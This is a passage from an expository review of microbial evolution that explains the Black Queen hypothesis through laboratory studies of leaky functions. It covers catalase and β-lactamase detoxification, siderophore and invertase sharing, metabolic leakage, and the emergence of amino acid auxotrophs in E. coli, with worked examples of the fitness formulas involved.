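The balance between helpers and beneficiaries is hardest to maintain when both live on the same food. Beneficiaries then compete directly with the cells that keep them alive, and only a shortage of the function can stop them from replacing the helpers. Morris, Papoulis and Lenski (2014) tested this with *E. coli* in *Coexistence of evolving bacteria stabilized by a shared Black Queen function*. They gave a mutant sensitive to hydrogen peroxide a plasmid (a small ring of DNA separate from the chromosome) with the gene for KatG, the kind of enzyme that *Prochlorococcus* lacks. Cells sometimes fail to pass on a plasmid when they divide, so cells without it appeared on their own.

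The plasmid-free cells outcompeted the others when there was no peroxide. With peroxide present, the two types coexisted for at least 1,200 generations in three separate populations, and the plasmid-free cells remained dependent throughout. Their proportions rose and fell as beneficial mutations arose in one type or the other.

The helpers also evolved. The plasmid came to reduce their fitness less (a lower B), and they removed peroxide faster than their ancestors had (a higher k). A lower B gives beneficiaries less of an advantage, but faster removal lets fewer helpers meet the need, so these changes would not necessarily make helpers more common.

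The experiment is good evidence that such a balance can last. But making KatG from the plasmid was a heavy burden for these cells, so the experiment provides little evidence of how much a wild bacterium would benefit from losing the gene.

### Which type becomes the helper

When two species both perform a leaky function, chance might decide which one loses it, since the first to produce a suitable mutant has a head start. Hesse and O'Brien suggest that species with large populations or high mutation rates are therefore more likely to become beneficiaries. In *Market forces determine the distribution of a leaky function*, Adkins-Jablonsky, Clark and colleagues (2021) tested whether the result was predictable when two types differed almost only in their food.

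Researchers altered *E. coli* to make one type that lived on the sugar mannose and another that lived on galactose. Neither could use the other's sugar, so they did not compete for sugar. Both carried a plasmid with the gene for β-lactamase, an enzyme that breaks down the antibiotic ampicillin. A cell with this enzyme also protects its neighbours, because it lowers the amount of ampicillin around them.

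The team grew the two types together with ampicillin for 500 generations. Sensitive cells of both types soon appeared and spread, and coexisted with resistant cells. In 15 of the 18 populations, the galactose type eventually lost resistance altogether, while in the other three neither type did. If each type had been equally likely to lose it, the same type would have lost it in all 15 populations only about once in 16,000 repetitions.

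The mannose type became the helper because it had less natural resistance to ampicillin, so losing the enzyme would harm it more. This was not because it was better at removing the drug. When there was no ampicillin, the enzyme reduced the fitness of both types equally.

The cost formula shows why even a modest difference between the types can decide which one keeps the enzyme. In an invented example, losing the enzyme lets either type grow 5% faster, but without any protection the mannose type cannot grow and the galactose type grows at half speed. If the community removes 95% as much ampicillin as full growth requires, the remaining ampicillin slows sensitive mannose cells by 5%, which cancels their gain. It slows sensitive galactose cells by only 2.5%, so they continue to spread. As they do, protection falls slightly below 95%, which favours resistant mannose cells, and these restore it.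 This continues until the galactose type has lost resistance completely and the mannose type removes all the ampicillin.

Adkins-Jablonsky and colleagues compare this to comparative advantage in economics, the principle that each party should specialise in the work for which it gives up least, even if another party is better at everything. The cell with the most to gain from keeping the enzyme becomes the helper, whether or not it is the most efficient one.

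Their own model extends the idea to communities that depend on several leaky functions, where it could produce a fairly equal division of labour. In the "shooting the moon" scenario, by contrast, a few helpers end up with most of the functions. We don't know which outcome is more common in nature. Wild species differ in mutation rate, population size and much else, and any of these differences could outweigh the one that settled the roles in this experiment.

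Resistant bacteria can also protect sensitive ones in living animals. Hesse and O'Brien describe experiments on mice with pneumonia in which bacteria sensitive to the antibiotic chloramphenicol survived treatment when resistant bacteria that inactivate the drug were present. But the researchers had introduced the sensitive strain, so the experiments show that beneficiaries can survive in an infection but not whether they evolve there.

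### A mutant that survives by living apart

In all these cases, a cell that loses the function grows faster while helpers are common. Schakel, Fritts and colleagues (2025) found in *Microbial cross-feeding stabilized by segregation of a dependent mutant* that a dependent mutant can persist even when it grows more slowly than its ancestor, as long as the two live partly apart.

The researchers studied nitrogen fixation, one of the functions that Morris and colleagues had proposed as candidates for Black Queen loss. The helper was *Rhodopseudomonas palustris*, a bacterium with a mutation that makes it release ammonium. The ancestor was the bacterium *Vibrio natriegens*, which can also fix its own nitrogen. They deleted one gene from *V. natriegens* to produce a mutant that could not fix nitrogen and needed the helper's ammonium. Both types of *V. natriegens* fed on glucose and released acids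 that the helper lived on.

The mutant's difficulty was that ammonium was scarce. Schakel and colleagues estimated growth rates with a standard formula:

μ = μmax × S / (S + K)

The growth rate is μmax × S / (K + S), where S is the nutrient's concentration in micromolar, μmax is the maximum growth rate on it, and K is the concentration that gives half that rate. The ancestor, living on nitrogen gas, grows at 0.25 × 622 / 722, or about 0.22 per hour. The mutant has a higher maximum of 0.43, but with only 2 micromolar ammonium and a K of 10, it grows at 0.43 × 2 / 12, or about 0.07 per hour. It would need about five times as much ammonium to grow as fast as the ancestor.

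The team then mixed mutant and ancestor in many proportions and measured how the mutant's share changed. They used the trend to calculate the share at which it would stay constant. A value between 0 and 1 means the two should coexist, because the mutant gains below that share and declines above it. In shaken flasks the value was 0.01, statistically indistinguishable from zero, so the mutant was expected to die out. In a computer model of the same community, the mutant would have needed a maximum growth rate eight times the ancestor's to survive.

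The mutant did not persist in unshaken flasks either. The team next injected the mutant and the helper into one side of a small vial of very soft gel, and the ancestor into the other. After six days, the mutant's calculated share was 0.77. When the ancestor was beside the helper and the mutant was alone on the far side, the share was 0.07, which still implies coexistence. Separation from the ancestor therefore mattered most, as long as some ammonium reached the mutant.

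The ancestor could still spread across the vial, but in the model the mutant had used up much of the glucose on its own side before the ancestor could take over there. Removing the mutant's assumed 10% advantage in maximum growth rate did not change the outcome. When the team stirred the gel before adding the bacteria, the gel broke up, the populations could overlap more, and the results moved back towards those in liquid.

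This coexistence differs from the balance in the Black Queen hypothesis. In the worked example, ancestors survive because the mutants run short of the function they have lost, whereas here the mutant needs protection and distance provides it. Morris and colleagues had expected spatial structure to affect which lineages lose genes, but not to replace the advantage of losing them.

The model's outcome also depends heavily on where the product is made. When Schakel and colleagues changed the model so that both nitrogen-fixing species made ammonium outside their cells, where every cell had equal access to it, the mutant became more common even in a well-mixed population, but only if losing the gene gave it a growth advantage. Most ammonium from real nitrogen fixation never leaves the cell that makes it. The benefit of removing a toxin from the surrounding water is much harder for a cell to keep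 to itself, which may be why the clearest laboratory cases of stable Black Queen loss involve detoxification.

The team placed the cells by hand and inferred coexistence from cultures that lasted only six days. In nature, currents, swimming or some other disturbance would have to separate a new mutant from its ancestor while leaving it near a helper, and do so again if the populations mixed. Schakel and colleagues think this is unlikely to happen for one mutation after another. Separation could explain how a single dependency begins, but if a lineage has lost many genes, some of those losses were probably advantageous.

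## Iron scavengers and shared sugar: dependence, cheating and by-products

Biologists often say that a microbe living on what its neighbours supply is cheating and that the neighbours are cooperating. Both words imply more than dependence. Two well-studied products that cells release, one that captures iron and one that splits sugar, help illustrate the difference.

### Two products that work outside the cell

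Iron dissolves poorly in the presence of oxygen, so iron shortage limits growth in many habitats. Many bacteria and fungi respond by releasing siderophores, molecules that bind iron tightly. Any cell with a matching receptor can then take in the loaded siderophore, whether or not that cell made it. According to *Community composition drives siderophore dynamics in multispecies bacterial communities*, making siderophores burdens cells more as iron runs short, because they turn up the genes involved. Mutants that make none, which can evolve within days, therefore save the most resources when siderophores are most useful.

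Yeast shares sugar in a similar way. Its enzyme invertase splits sucrose into glucose and fructose just outside the cell membrane. The cell that made the enzyme captures only about 1% of this sugar, and the rest drifts away to other cells, according to *Feedback between population and evolutionary dynamics determines the fate of social microbial populations* (2013).

That 1% can keep producers from dying out. Suppose growth is proportional to sugar, and making invertase slows growth by 2%. Each producer makes 100 units of sugar, keeps one and loses 99 to a pool that all cells share equally. If nearly every cell is a producer, a mutant that makes no invertase gets 99 units where a producer gets 100, but it avoids the 2% slowdown and grows about 1% faster. If only one cell in ten is a producer, a mutant gets 9.9 units and a producer 10.9, and the extra unit more than makes up for the slowdown.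 The two types grow equally fast when about half the cells are producers.

Real yeast follows the same pattern, with a threshold. When there are too few producers, they grow slowly on the little glucose they keep, and non-producers grow even more slowly. Above the threshold, both types grow fast, and non-producers grow faster. Non-producers do not depend completely on producers, because both types can also take up sucrose whole, as MacLean, Fuentes-Hernandez and colleagues (2010) note in *A Mixture of “Cheats” and “Co-Operators” Can Enable Maximal Group Benefit*. As the title suggests, a population can do better with some non-producers than with none.

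### Cheating, dependence and by-products

*Social semantics* (West, Griffin and Gardner, 2007) defines a cheater as an individual that does not cooperate, or does less than its fair share, but can still gain from others' cooperation. Behaviour counts as cooperation only if selection favours it at least partly for its effect on the recipient, so a cell can cheat only if others cooperate in this sense.

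In a by-product mutualism, two organisms each benefit from something the other does for its own benefit. West and colleagues imagine two species of bacteria that feed on each other's waste. Both gain, but neither produces waste because doing so helps the other, so the researchers do not count this as cooperation.

| | Cheating | Black Queen dependence | By-product mutualism |
|---|---|---|---|
| What selection favours | Using a cooperative product without contributing | Losing a function that neighbours already supply | Activities that benefit the organism performing them |
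| Effect on the supplier | Harm | Harm only if both compete for the same resource | Benefit |
| Whether relatedness matters | Yes, it can protect cooperation from cheats | Not required | Not required |

These labels describe relationships, so several can apply to the same molecule. Hesse and O'Brien regard siderophores as probably cooperative within a species, because selection favours them partly for helping genetically identical cells nearby. Any benefit to other species is incidental. A mutant of the same species that stops making siderophores may be a cheat, while another species that relies on them is only dependent.

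### Hamilton's rule

Evolutionary biologists explain costly help between relatives with Hamilton's rule. Selection favours helping when

rB > C

Here B is the recipient's gain in reproduction and C is the helper's loss. In the formulas for gene loss, B is instead what the mutant saves and C is what it loses. The relatedness r is 1 for genetically identical cells and 0 for individuals no more alike genetically than two members of the population picked at random.

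Suppose that making a siderophore reduces a cell's reproduction by 2% and raises its neighbours' by 10% in total. Selection favours making it if relatedness, r, is above 0.2. In a colony that grew from one cell, r is close to 1. If stirring mixes producers and non-producers thoroughly, r is close to 0 and selection favours non-producers. In kin selection, a trait spreads because it benefits relatives. Cells don't have to recognise their relatives for this to happen, as it is enough that offspring stay near their parent.

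The Black Queen account does not depend on Hamilton's rule because the helper makes no sacrifice for others. A bacterium that protects itself with catalase would need the enzyme even if it were unrelated to its neighbours (r = 0). Morris and colleagues accept that relatedness can still affect which lineages lose genes, since a cell's nearest neighbours are often its relatives.

### How much cooperation is an illusion

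Hesse and O'Brien argue that microbiologists create a needless puzzle when, as they often do, they describe any case of one species helping another to grow as cooperation. If helping left a species worse off, it would need some benefit in return, because the two species are not close relatives. No return benefit is needed when the help is a by-product. For example, a cell that releases a waste product loses nothing when a neighbour eats it, and the neighbour saves the resources it would have used to make the substance.

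This argument shifts the burden of proof, but it does not show that the Black Queen process produced any particular dependence. Hesse and O'Brien acknowledge that most of the evidence comes from comparing genomes, which often cannot show whether a species lost the ability to make something or gained the ability to use what others release. The difference matters because a species that has lost a gene still competes with its neighbours for the same food, whereas one that has evolved to live on their waste competes with them less.

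### A mutant among its ancestors

A new mutant usually arises among its ancestors and eats the same food, so if it spreads, it does so at their expense. Morris and colleagues accept that "cheater" may then be the right word. Their standard example is *Myxococcus xanthus*, a bacterium whose cells gather into a structure that spreads spores. Most of the cells become non-dividing stalk. Mutants that rarely become stalk produce more than their share of spores, and as they spread, the whole population can produce fewer spores.

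The usual laboratory test for cheating compares how strains grow alone with how they grow in a mixture. In *Adaptation to public goods cheats in Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, siderophore producers grew faster than non-producers when each grew alone with little iron, but non-producers grew faster in an equal mixture. Non-producers can't exploit all siderophores this way. In *Genetic architecture constrains exploitation of siderophore cooperation in the bacterium Burkholderia cenocepacia*, a non-producer outcompeted cells making the siderophore pyochelin when iron was scarce, but lost under all conditions to cells making another siderophore, ornibactin.

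This test can't distinguish a cheat from a Black Queen beneficiary that competes with its ancestor. The *E. coli* cells that lost the plasmid carrying the KatG gene would also pass the test, because they need protection from peroxide but grow faster than the cells that provide it. They harm their helpers, as cheats do, but KatG protects the cell that makes it, so there need not have been any cooperation to exploit. It is more accurate to say that such a mutant exploits its ancestor, and to keep "cheat" for cases where someone has shown that selection favoured the function partly for its effect on others.

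A mutant may also stop doing harm, without itself changing, once its ancestor has gone and an unrelated species supplies the function. Morris and colleagues suggest that *Prochlorococcus* may even have benefited its helpers by losing genes, if faster growth allowed it to release more of the organic carbon they eat.

### Looking for cheats outside pure cultures

In *No effect of intraspecific relatedness on public goods cooperation in a complex community*, O'Brien, Hesse and colleagues (2018) tested whether a natural community could replace a bacterium's own siderophores, using *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* and a mutant that made neither of its two siderophores. Siderophores also bind copper and keep it out of cells, which makes the surroundings less toxic. A neighbour needs the right receptor to use captured iron, but not to benefit from the removal of copper. Copper pollution therefore makes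 siderophores useful to many more species.

The team filled 72 dishes with sterilised compost and added producers, mutants or an equal mixture. Half the dishes also received microbes from ordinary compost, and half received copper a day later. After five more days, in copper dishes without the compost microbes, mutants growing without producers had grown more slowly than producers. In copper dishes with those microbes, the two types grew equally fast. Without copper, the microbes did not change how the mutants compared with producers.

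The mutants did only as well as the producers, so losing the siderophores brought no measurable gain. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that drift, rather than selection, may drive such losses. With six dishes per treatment and five days of growth, the experiment could not have detected an advantage as small as the 0.2% estimated for losing catalase. The compost also seemed to be short of iron, so poorer access to iron may have offset what the mutants saved by not making siderophores. The team inferred the effect of other microbes' siderophores from the difference between two otherwise nearly identical strains, without measuring those siderophores directly.

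Producers grew equally well in copper with or without mutants beside them. The mutants benefited from the producers without detectably harming them, so they did not behave like cheats in this experiment, even though both belonged to the same species.

Survey results from wild microbes differ for the two products. *Siderophore cheating and cheating resistance shape competition for iron in soil and freshwater Pseudomonas communities* reports that strains making little or no pyoverdine, a siderophore, are common in soil and ponds. These strains probably descend from producers. Some have lost some of the pyoverdine genes, while others have a complete set that is largely inactive. Both kinds still have several pyoverdine receptors and can use what other strains make.

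In yeast, by contrast, Bozdag and Greig (2014), in *The genetics of a putative social trait in natural populations of yeast*, found that all 110 strains they examined from natural habitats made invertase. They suggest that differences in invertase genes elsewhere may reflect how much sucrose is available locally. Where there is no sucrose, yeast has no use for the enzyme whatever its neighbours do, so a strain without it need not be a cheat. Invertase is a good laboratory model of cheating, but there is little evidence that yeast cheats this way in nature.

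### Why cells leak

Siderophores and invertase benefit neighbours because they work outside the cell membrane. Amino acids and vitamins also benefit neighbours, but this is harder to explain because the cells that make them use them internally. Gude, Pherribo and Taga (2020), in *Emergence of Metabolite Provisioning as a By-Product of Evolved Biological Functions*, propose that these molecules escape as a side effect of other processes.

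Cell death is one source of shared nutrients. Viruses burst an estimated 20 to 40% of marine microbial biomass every day, spilling the cells' contents. A single burst feeds the neighbours only briefly, but a mutant that cannot make a nutrient needs it continuously. Gude and colleagues suggest that many populations bursting at different times could together provide a steady supply, though they acknowledge little direct evidence for these overlapping cycles.

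Living cells also pump out nutrients. *E. coli* has exporters for the amino acid cysteine, probably because too much of it is toxic. Some surplus is hard to avoid, because one starting material often feeds several pathways, and a cell that makes enough of one product may make too much of another. A pathway's output can also vary greatly by chance, since at least a tenth of *E. coli*'s proteins are present in fewer than ten copies per cell. Selection may favour making slightly too much of an essential amino acid on average, because a shortage always slows growth, while a surplus does less harm if the cell can export it. Hesse and O'Brien add that stress can increase leakage by making membranes more permeable.

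Leakage might even speed up the growth of the leaking cell. Yamagishi, Saito and Kaneko (2019), in *The advantage of leakage of essential metabolites and resultant symbiosis of diverse species*, modelled a cell that turns a nutrient into two intermediate substances. It makes enzymes from the first and new cell material from the second. The enzymes help make more of the first intermediate, so enzyme production reinforces itself and can take too much of the nutrient. If some of the first intermediate leaks out, enzyme production slows down, more nutrient goes into cell material, and the cell may grow faster.

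Leaking the second intermediate can help too, for a less obvious reason. The growth rate in the model is

μ = k × M × E

where M is the concentration of the second intermediate, E is the concentration of the enzyme that turns it into cell material, and k is a constant. As the cell grows, it dilutes everything inside it, including the enzyme. A leak that lowers M weakens this dilution, so E rises, and it can rise a long way because the enzyme promotes its own production. If M fell by 10% and E rose by 20%, growth would be 0.9 × 1.2, or 1.08 times what it was.

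In the model, both effects require some reactions in which molecules act on each other, as enzymes do, and not just reactions that convert one molecule into others. When Yamagishi and colleagues generated random networks of 20 chemicals with such reactions, more than half of the moderately connected networks contained at least one chemical whose leakage increased growth. Real cells may be able to get the same benefit by making less of the chemical. Ramesh and colleagues also found that *E. coli* leaks little, so the mechanism cannot be adding much to the supply around it.

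If leaking does help the leaker, a neighbour that consumes the leaked substance helps it too, because otherwise the substance builds up outside and slows further leakage. In the model, a leaking type and a consuming type could both grow faster together than either did alone. This would be a by-product mutualism, which doesn't require the two to be related.

### From dependence to cooperation

Hesse and O'Brien describe how gene loss could eventually lead to real cooperation between two types of microbe, A and B:

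1. Both types make two leaky products for their own use.
2. B loses the ability to make one product and depends on A for it.
3. A loses the ability to make the other product and depends on B.
4. Each evolves to make more than it needs, because a better-fed partner supplies more in return.

Only the last step counts as cooperation under their definition. Fullmer, Soucy and Gogarten (2015) use the word more loosely in *The pan-genome as a shared genomic resource*, arguing that mutual cheating leads to mutual dependence and "therefore cooperation". They imagine a community in which every cell has lost some functions and supplies others, so no single cell could found a new population. Such strong interdependence can arise even if no cell makes extra for a partner.

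Growing faster together doesn't prove cooperation either. *Paradoxes in Leaky Microbial Trade* (Kallus, Miller and Libby, 2016) models two types of cell that both need the same two leaky substances, each type being better at making a different one. Each type adjusted its output only to maximise its own growth. They tended to specialise in what they made best, and wherever they coexisted, the mixed population grew faster than either type alone. To show cooperation, researchers would need to compare a partner that makes extra with an otherwise similar one that does not, and natural communities rarely provide such a pair.

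The fourth step also brings back the problem of cheating, which the Black Queen account avoids. If an A cell spends resources on feeding B, the extra product that B releases in return also reaches A cells that spent nothing. Those cells can now cheat, because there is cooperation to exploit. Gude and colleagues note that stable exchange therefore requires some way to exclude cheats. Relatedness could help again if an A cell's offspring stay close to the B cells it feeds and so receive most of the return.

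## Bacteria that stop making amino acids

Amino acids are a demanding test of the Black Queen hypothesis because they reach neighbouring cells only if they escape from the cell that made them. They are also a convenient test, because researchers can delete a gene for making an amino acid, grow cells with or without that amino acid in the medium, and see which cells grow faster.

### Deleting one gene at a time

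D'Souza, Waschina and colleagues (2014), in *Less is more*, deleted single genes from *E. coli* and another bacterium, *Acinetobacter baylyi*, to make 20 auxotrophs, mutants that each could not make one particular amino acid, vitamin or nucleobase (a building block of DNA and RNA). The team grew each mutant together with its unaltered ancestor in a medium containing the missing substance. Almost all the mutants outgrew their ancestors, by around 13%.

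To compare two competitors, the team calculated a growth rate for each over one day:

M = ln(Nf / Ni) / 24

Ni is the number of cells at the start and Nf is the number after 24 hours. The mutant's relative fitness is its M divided by the ancestor's. If the ancestor multiplies 1,000-fold in a day, a mutant with a 13% advantage multiplies about 2,450-fold, so an even mixture becomes roughly five mutants to two ancestors. With the 0.2% advantage estimated for losing catalase, the mutants would outnumber the ancestors by only 1.4%.

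The advantage depended on a generous supply of the missing nutrient. Waschina's thesis *Evolutionary systems biology of bacterial metabolic adaptation*, which includes the study, reports that *E. coli* mutants unable to make an amino acid or nucleobase needed 25 to 200 micromolar of it to outcompete their ancestor. Those unable to make a vitamin needed less than 1 micromolar. Of the 16 *E. coli* mutants, 14 won at some concentration. Three of the four *Acinetobacter* mutants also won, but their advantage changed with concentration in the opposite direction, and nobody knows why. Added arginine slowed the growth of normal *E. coli*, which probably explains why the mutant that couldn't make arginine reached a higher density than its ancestor when the two grew separately.

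An advantage of 13% is surprisingly large for the loss of one gene. To find out why, the team deleted different genes from the pathways for arginine, histidine and tryptophan. At some concentrations, deleting a gene near the end of a pathway helped more than deleting one near the beginning. *E. coli* also tends to make more protein for the later steps, so the mutants may have gained by making less protein. But Waschina cites a 1978 experiment by Dykhuizen that found no such saving in tryptophan auxotrophs. The mutants may instead have rearranged their metabolism or become better at taking up amino acids.

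Further losses seem to bring smaller gains. In *Plasticity and epistasis strongly affect bacterial fitness after losing multiple metabolic genes*, D'Souza, Waschina and colleagues (2015) deleted the genes for making one, two or three amino acids from *E. coli* and found that fitness rose more slowly as the cell lost more functions. For amino acids, at least, this counts against the "shooting the moon" scenario, in which each loss makes the next more beneficial. The same study compared the metabolic networks of 1,432 bacteria and found that most pairs of auxotrophies occurred together more often than expected by chance. That could happen without one loss favouring another, since a place rich in one amino acid is usually rich in others.

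### Two thousand generations with and without amino acids

Experiments with engineered mutants can show that a loss is beneficial, but not that such mutants arise and spread on their own. D'Souza and Kost (2016), in *Experimental Evolution of Metabolic Dependency in Bacteria*, therefore started with *E. coli* that could make every amino acid. They kept eight populations in a medium with all 20 amino acids and eight in a medium with none. Every day they moved 1,000 cells from each population into fresh medium, and at intervals they tested 1,000 colonies from each for auxotrophs.

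| Generations | Supplied populations with auxotrophs (out of 8) | Auxotrophs' share in those populations |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0 | None found |
| 1,000 | 4 | 0.8–2.5% |
| 1,500 | 2 | 5.7–20% |
| 2,000 | 6 | 0.6–7.5% |

The auxotrophs in the populations given amino acids were unable to make ten amino acids on average, and some needed all 20. Auxotrophs also appeared during the experiment in three of the populations without added amino acids, at about 1 to 2% of cells, but were not found there at the end. These auxotrophs typically needed only one or two amino acids, which they must have got from other cells.

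The counts probably miss some auxotrophs. A type that makes up less than 0.1% of a population will often be absent from a sample of 1,000 colonies. It will also often be absent from the 1,000 cells that start the next day's culture, so many new mutants must have disappeared by chance before selection could favour them.

The supplied populations came to rely on amino acids more widely than the number of auxotrophs suggests. At the start, amino acids slowed the growth of several populations. By the end, seven of the eight grew faster with amino acids than without them. Auxotrophs were too rare to account for this change, so the prototrophs, which could still make their own amino acids, had probably adapted to the supply as well.

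When amino acids were present, the evolved auxotrophs outcompeted the original *E. coli*. But they had also gained other mutations, and prototrophs from the same populations beat the ancestor too, so this result alone doesn't show that losing the ability to make amino acids was an advantage. To separate the effects, D'Souza and Kost put each of 13 mutations found only in auxotrophs into the ancestor. Seven made it an auxotroph, and four of those seven also made it significantly fitter when amino acids were present. The other three had no clear effect on fitness. Selection had therefore favoured some of the losses directly, while others may have spread by chance or alongside a beneficial mutation in the same cell.

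Of the eight auxotrophs whose genomes the team sequenced, only one had lost genes for building amino acids, through a deletion of 20 genes that included two needed for making proline. Several others had mutations in genes that regulate many other genes. Two had the same change in RNA polymerase, the enzyme that transcribes DNA into RNA, and both needed lysine and tryptophan. A single regulatory mutation can thus make a bacterium need several amino acids. It may also be easier to reverse than a deletion, since the genes for making the amino acids are still there.

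The auxotrophs never replaced the prototrophs. When D'Souza and Kost mixed the two types at a ratio of 1 to 100, the rarer type increased, even in a medium without amino acids. This advantage of being rare, called negative frequency dependence, probably kept both types in the population. In the medium with added amino acids, auxotrophs started growing sooner than prototrophs but also stopped sooner, probably because they had used up the added amino acids and had to live on what prototrophs released. The prototrophs could keep growing until the sugar ran out.

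### When leakage is too low

Most of the auxotrophs in that experiment evolved in a medium full of amino acids. The Black Queen hypothesis also requires that a mutant can spread when its neighbours are the only suppliers. Ramesh and colleagues placed *E. coli* mutants that could not make methionine, tryptophan or proline among normal cells, with the mutants making up about a tenth of the cells at the start. They watched the cells under a microscope in tiny chambers with fresh medium flowing past. The mutants could not spread, because too little of the amino acids they needed leaked to them.

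| Medium | Auxotrophs' growth rate (per hour) | Normal cells' growth rate (per hour) |
|---|---|---|
| No amino acids | 0.23 | 0.70 |
| Missing amino acid added | 0.90 | 0.84 |

The auxotrophs grew 7% faster than normal cells when the amino acid was added, enough to double their ratio to them about every 12 hours. If the auxotrophs relied only on leaked amino acid, that ratio would halve every hour and a half.

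Ramesh and colleagues fitted a mathematical model to these measurements and found that the loss would be worthwhile only if leakage were about 25 times what they inferred from the auxotrophs' growth. The auxotrophs grew a third as fast as normal cells, but tripling the leakage would not be enough, because in the model their growth rises less than proportionally with leakage.

The auxotrophs also slowed one another's growth. Daughter cells stay close together, so a dividing auxotroph soon has other auxotrophs as neighbours, and leaked amino acids travel only a few micrometres. A 10% increase in the share of auxotrophs within 5 micrometres of a cell was associated with a 7 to 12% fall in its growth, depending on the amino acid. Normal cells also grew slightly more slowly beside auxotrophs, perhaps because the auxotrophs took up amino acids that the normal cells would otherwise have reabsorbed.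 Negative frequency dependence occurred here too, but it did not produce a stable mixture because normal cells outcompeted the auxotrophs even when the auxotrophs were rare.

The ancestor was the only supplier in these chambers, so the mutants could not survive by living away from it. The nitrogen-dependent mutant that Schakel and colleagues studied could do so because it had a separate helper to live beside.

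The auxotrophs that D'Souza and Kost isolated could also increase from rarity without added amino acids, though it is less obvious why. Evolving alongside prototrophs for many generations helped some of them. Auxotrophs from populations supplied with amino acids grew better beside the prototrophs they had evolved with than beside the original *E. coli*. But those from unsupplied populations grew equally well beside either, so adaptation to a partner can't be the whole explanation.

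Starvation is another likely reason. In the long experiment, each day's growth ended when food ran out, and starving cells may excrete amino acids or spill them when they die. The cells in the microscope chambers never starved. Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that starvation, stress and cell death could all raise the supply, and that their experiment included none of them. The 25-fold shortfall is therefore an estimate for well-fed *E. coli* surrounded by other *E. coli*.

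Other species may supply an auxotroph better than its own species does. In *Metabolic dissimilarity determines the establishment of cross-feeding interactions in bacteria*, Giri, Oña and colleagues (2021) found that auxotrophs readily grew on what other bacteria released, and grew better the more the supplier's metabolism differed from their own. By this measure, a new mutant surrounded by its ancestors has the least suitable neighbours. An auxotroph might therefore do better in a mixed community than in the single-species populations that researchers usually study.

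### Turning a gene down

Even a plentiful supply does not always lead to gene loss. Chuang and colleagues grew *E. coli* and *Rhodopseudomonas palustris* together in ten mixed cultures, and each species alone in ten pure cultures, for 650 to 800 generations. In the mixed cultures, *R. palustris* supplied adenine and the ammonium that *E. coli* needed for nitrogen, and lived on acids that *E. coli* produced from glucose. *E. coli* kept its own genes for making adenine but lowered their expression.

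Adenine itself probably reduced the genes' activity. Adding it to a pure culture of *E. coli* lowered the activity of *purH*, one of the genes needed to make adenine, to 12% of its usual level, compared with 20% in the mixed cultures.

Turning a gene down can save most of what deleting it would save, because making the protein takes far more energy than copying the DNA. For the arginine, histidine and tryptophan pathways, Waschina puts the difference at about 34 times. Suppose that copying a gene takes 1 unit of energy and making its protein takes 34, for a total of 35. If the cell cuts protein production to a fifth, it spends 1 + 6.8, or 7.8 units, which saves 78% of the total. Deleting the gene would save only the remaining 22%. (This assumes that the amount of protein falls as much as the gene's activity.)

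A cell that silences a gene for making a nutrient can turn it back on when the nutrient runs short. Suppose a mutant that has lost the gene grows 0.2% faster than normal cells while the nutrient is available, but misses one division during a shortage. Its ratio to normal cells halves, and it needs 500 generations of plenty to recover. With a 7% advantage, it would need only 14. Brief shortages can therefore protect a silenced gene from loss when losing it gives a small growth advantage, but not when the advantage is large.

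Cells can turn genes down, so it is puzzling that amino acid auxotrophs gain an advantage. Ramesh and colleagues suggest that normal *E. coli* keeps making some of the enzymes even when the amino acid is plentiful, and that auxotrophs gain by saving the resources this takes. Their three auxotrophs had almost identical advantages, although the amino acids differ in how much energy they take to make. This is possibly because cells control the pathways that need more energy more strictly, so each pathway still uses a similar amount of resources when its amino acid is plentiful. The regulatory mutations that D'Souza and Kost found may work in much the same way, by permanently turning down pathways that a normal cell turns down only in part.

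Chuang and colleagues' experiment had a similar result for iron. *R. palustris* makes siderophores, but its siderophore genes were only about 20% as active in the mixed cultures as in pure ones, probably because *E. coli* somehow made iron easier to get. Mutations in these genes became common only in pure cultures, where the genes were highly active. The mutants could presumably use siderophores made by other *R. palustris* cells.

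The pure cultures of *E. coli* also produced more dependent cells than the mixed ones. Ten of the 40 isolates from the pure cultures could not grow in a simple medium, while all those from the mixed cultures could. Adding adenine allowed four of the ten to grow, but the team did not identify what the other six needed. Chuang and colleagues suspect that the dependent cells lived on substances from other *E. coli*, and that the much larger *R. palustris* population prevented this in the mixed cultures. Starvation may also have contributed, since only the pure cultures ran out of food before each weekly transfer, and the auxotrophs in D'Souza and Kost's experiment also starved regularly.

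A supply can also favour gene loss for reasons other than saving resources. In older mixed cultures with a different *E. coli* strain, a few cells acquired mutations in the genes for making adenine. Adenine is toxic to that strain because a defect in another gene upsets the balance between two kinds of building block for DNA and RNA. Deleting *purH* removed the toxicity. The mutations probably helped mainly by protecting the cells from adenine, but a biologist who found only the broken genes beside a neighbour releasing adenine might easily mistake this for a Black Queen loss.

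### How common auxotrophs are

Auxotrophs seem to be very common in nature, but the best-known estimates come from genomes rather than from growing the bacteria. *Less is more* includes a survey of 949 bacterial genomes for the ability to make 20 amino acids, three vitamins and two nucleobases. It predicted that 76% of the bacteria could not make at least one of them. The pathways most often missing were those for asparagine, phenylalanine and the vitamin biotin, each absent from more than a third of the genomes. The pathways for proline and isoleucine were each absent from about 7%.

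| Way of life | Genomes | Predicted auxotrophs | Typical number of needs per auxotroph (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free-living | 246 | 85% | 2 |
| In the gut | 111 | 64% | 2 |
| Inside host cells | 57 | 91% | 20 |

The survey over-represented bacteria of medical or industrial interest, so these percentages do not describe bacteria in general. They also vary greatly between groups. In the family that includes *E. coli*, only 13% of the genomes appeared to belong to auxotrophs.

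Predicting auxotrophy from a genome can produce both false positives and false negatives. The survey counted a bacterium as an auxotroph only if every known route to the substance lacked more than half its steps. This guards against mistaking one unrecognised gene for a missing ability, but it misses many real auxotrophs. Making tryptophan takes five enzymes, so a cell that has lost only one would still count as a prototroph. The rule would miss the tryptophan auxotrophs in both *Less is more* and the microscope experiment, as well as auxotrophs whose genes are intact but turned down by a regulatory mutation.

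The opposite error occurs when a bacterium makes a substance by a route biologists have not discovered, or with an enzyme the software does not recognise. Waschina checked about 190 metabolic models that software had built from genomes, and some of the needs they predicted cannot be real. In 26% of the models, for example, the cell could not make one kind of transfer RNA, a molecule that every cell needs for building proteins and makes for itself. In another 24%, the cell could not make the vitamin thiamine, and it is much harder to tell here whether the gap is an error or a real dependence.

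Growing a bacterium without the nutrient is a better test, but it works only for species that grow in a laboratory, and other ingredients in the medium can still make the result misleading. Chuang and colleagues mention a large survey of soil bacteria whose researchers left out nucleotides, the larger building blocks that contain nucleobases, because nucleotides slowed the growth of many isolates. A bacterium that failed to grow in a medium containing nucleotides might seem to need a missing nutrient when the nucleotides were inhibiting its growth.

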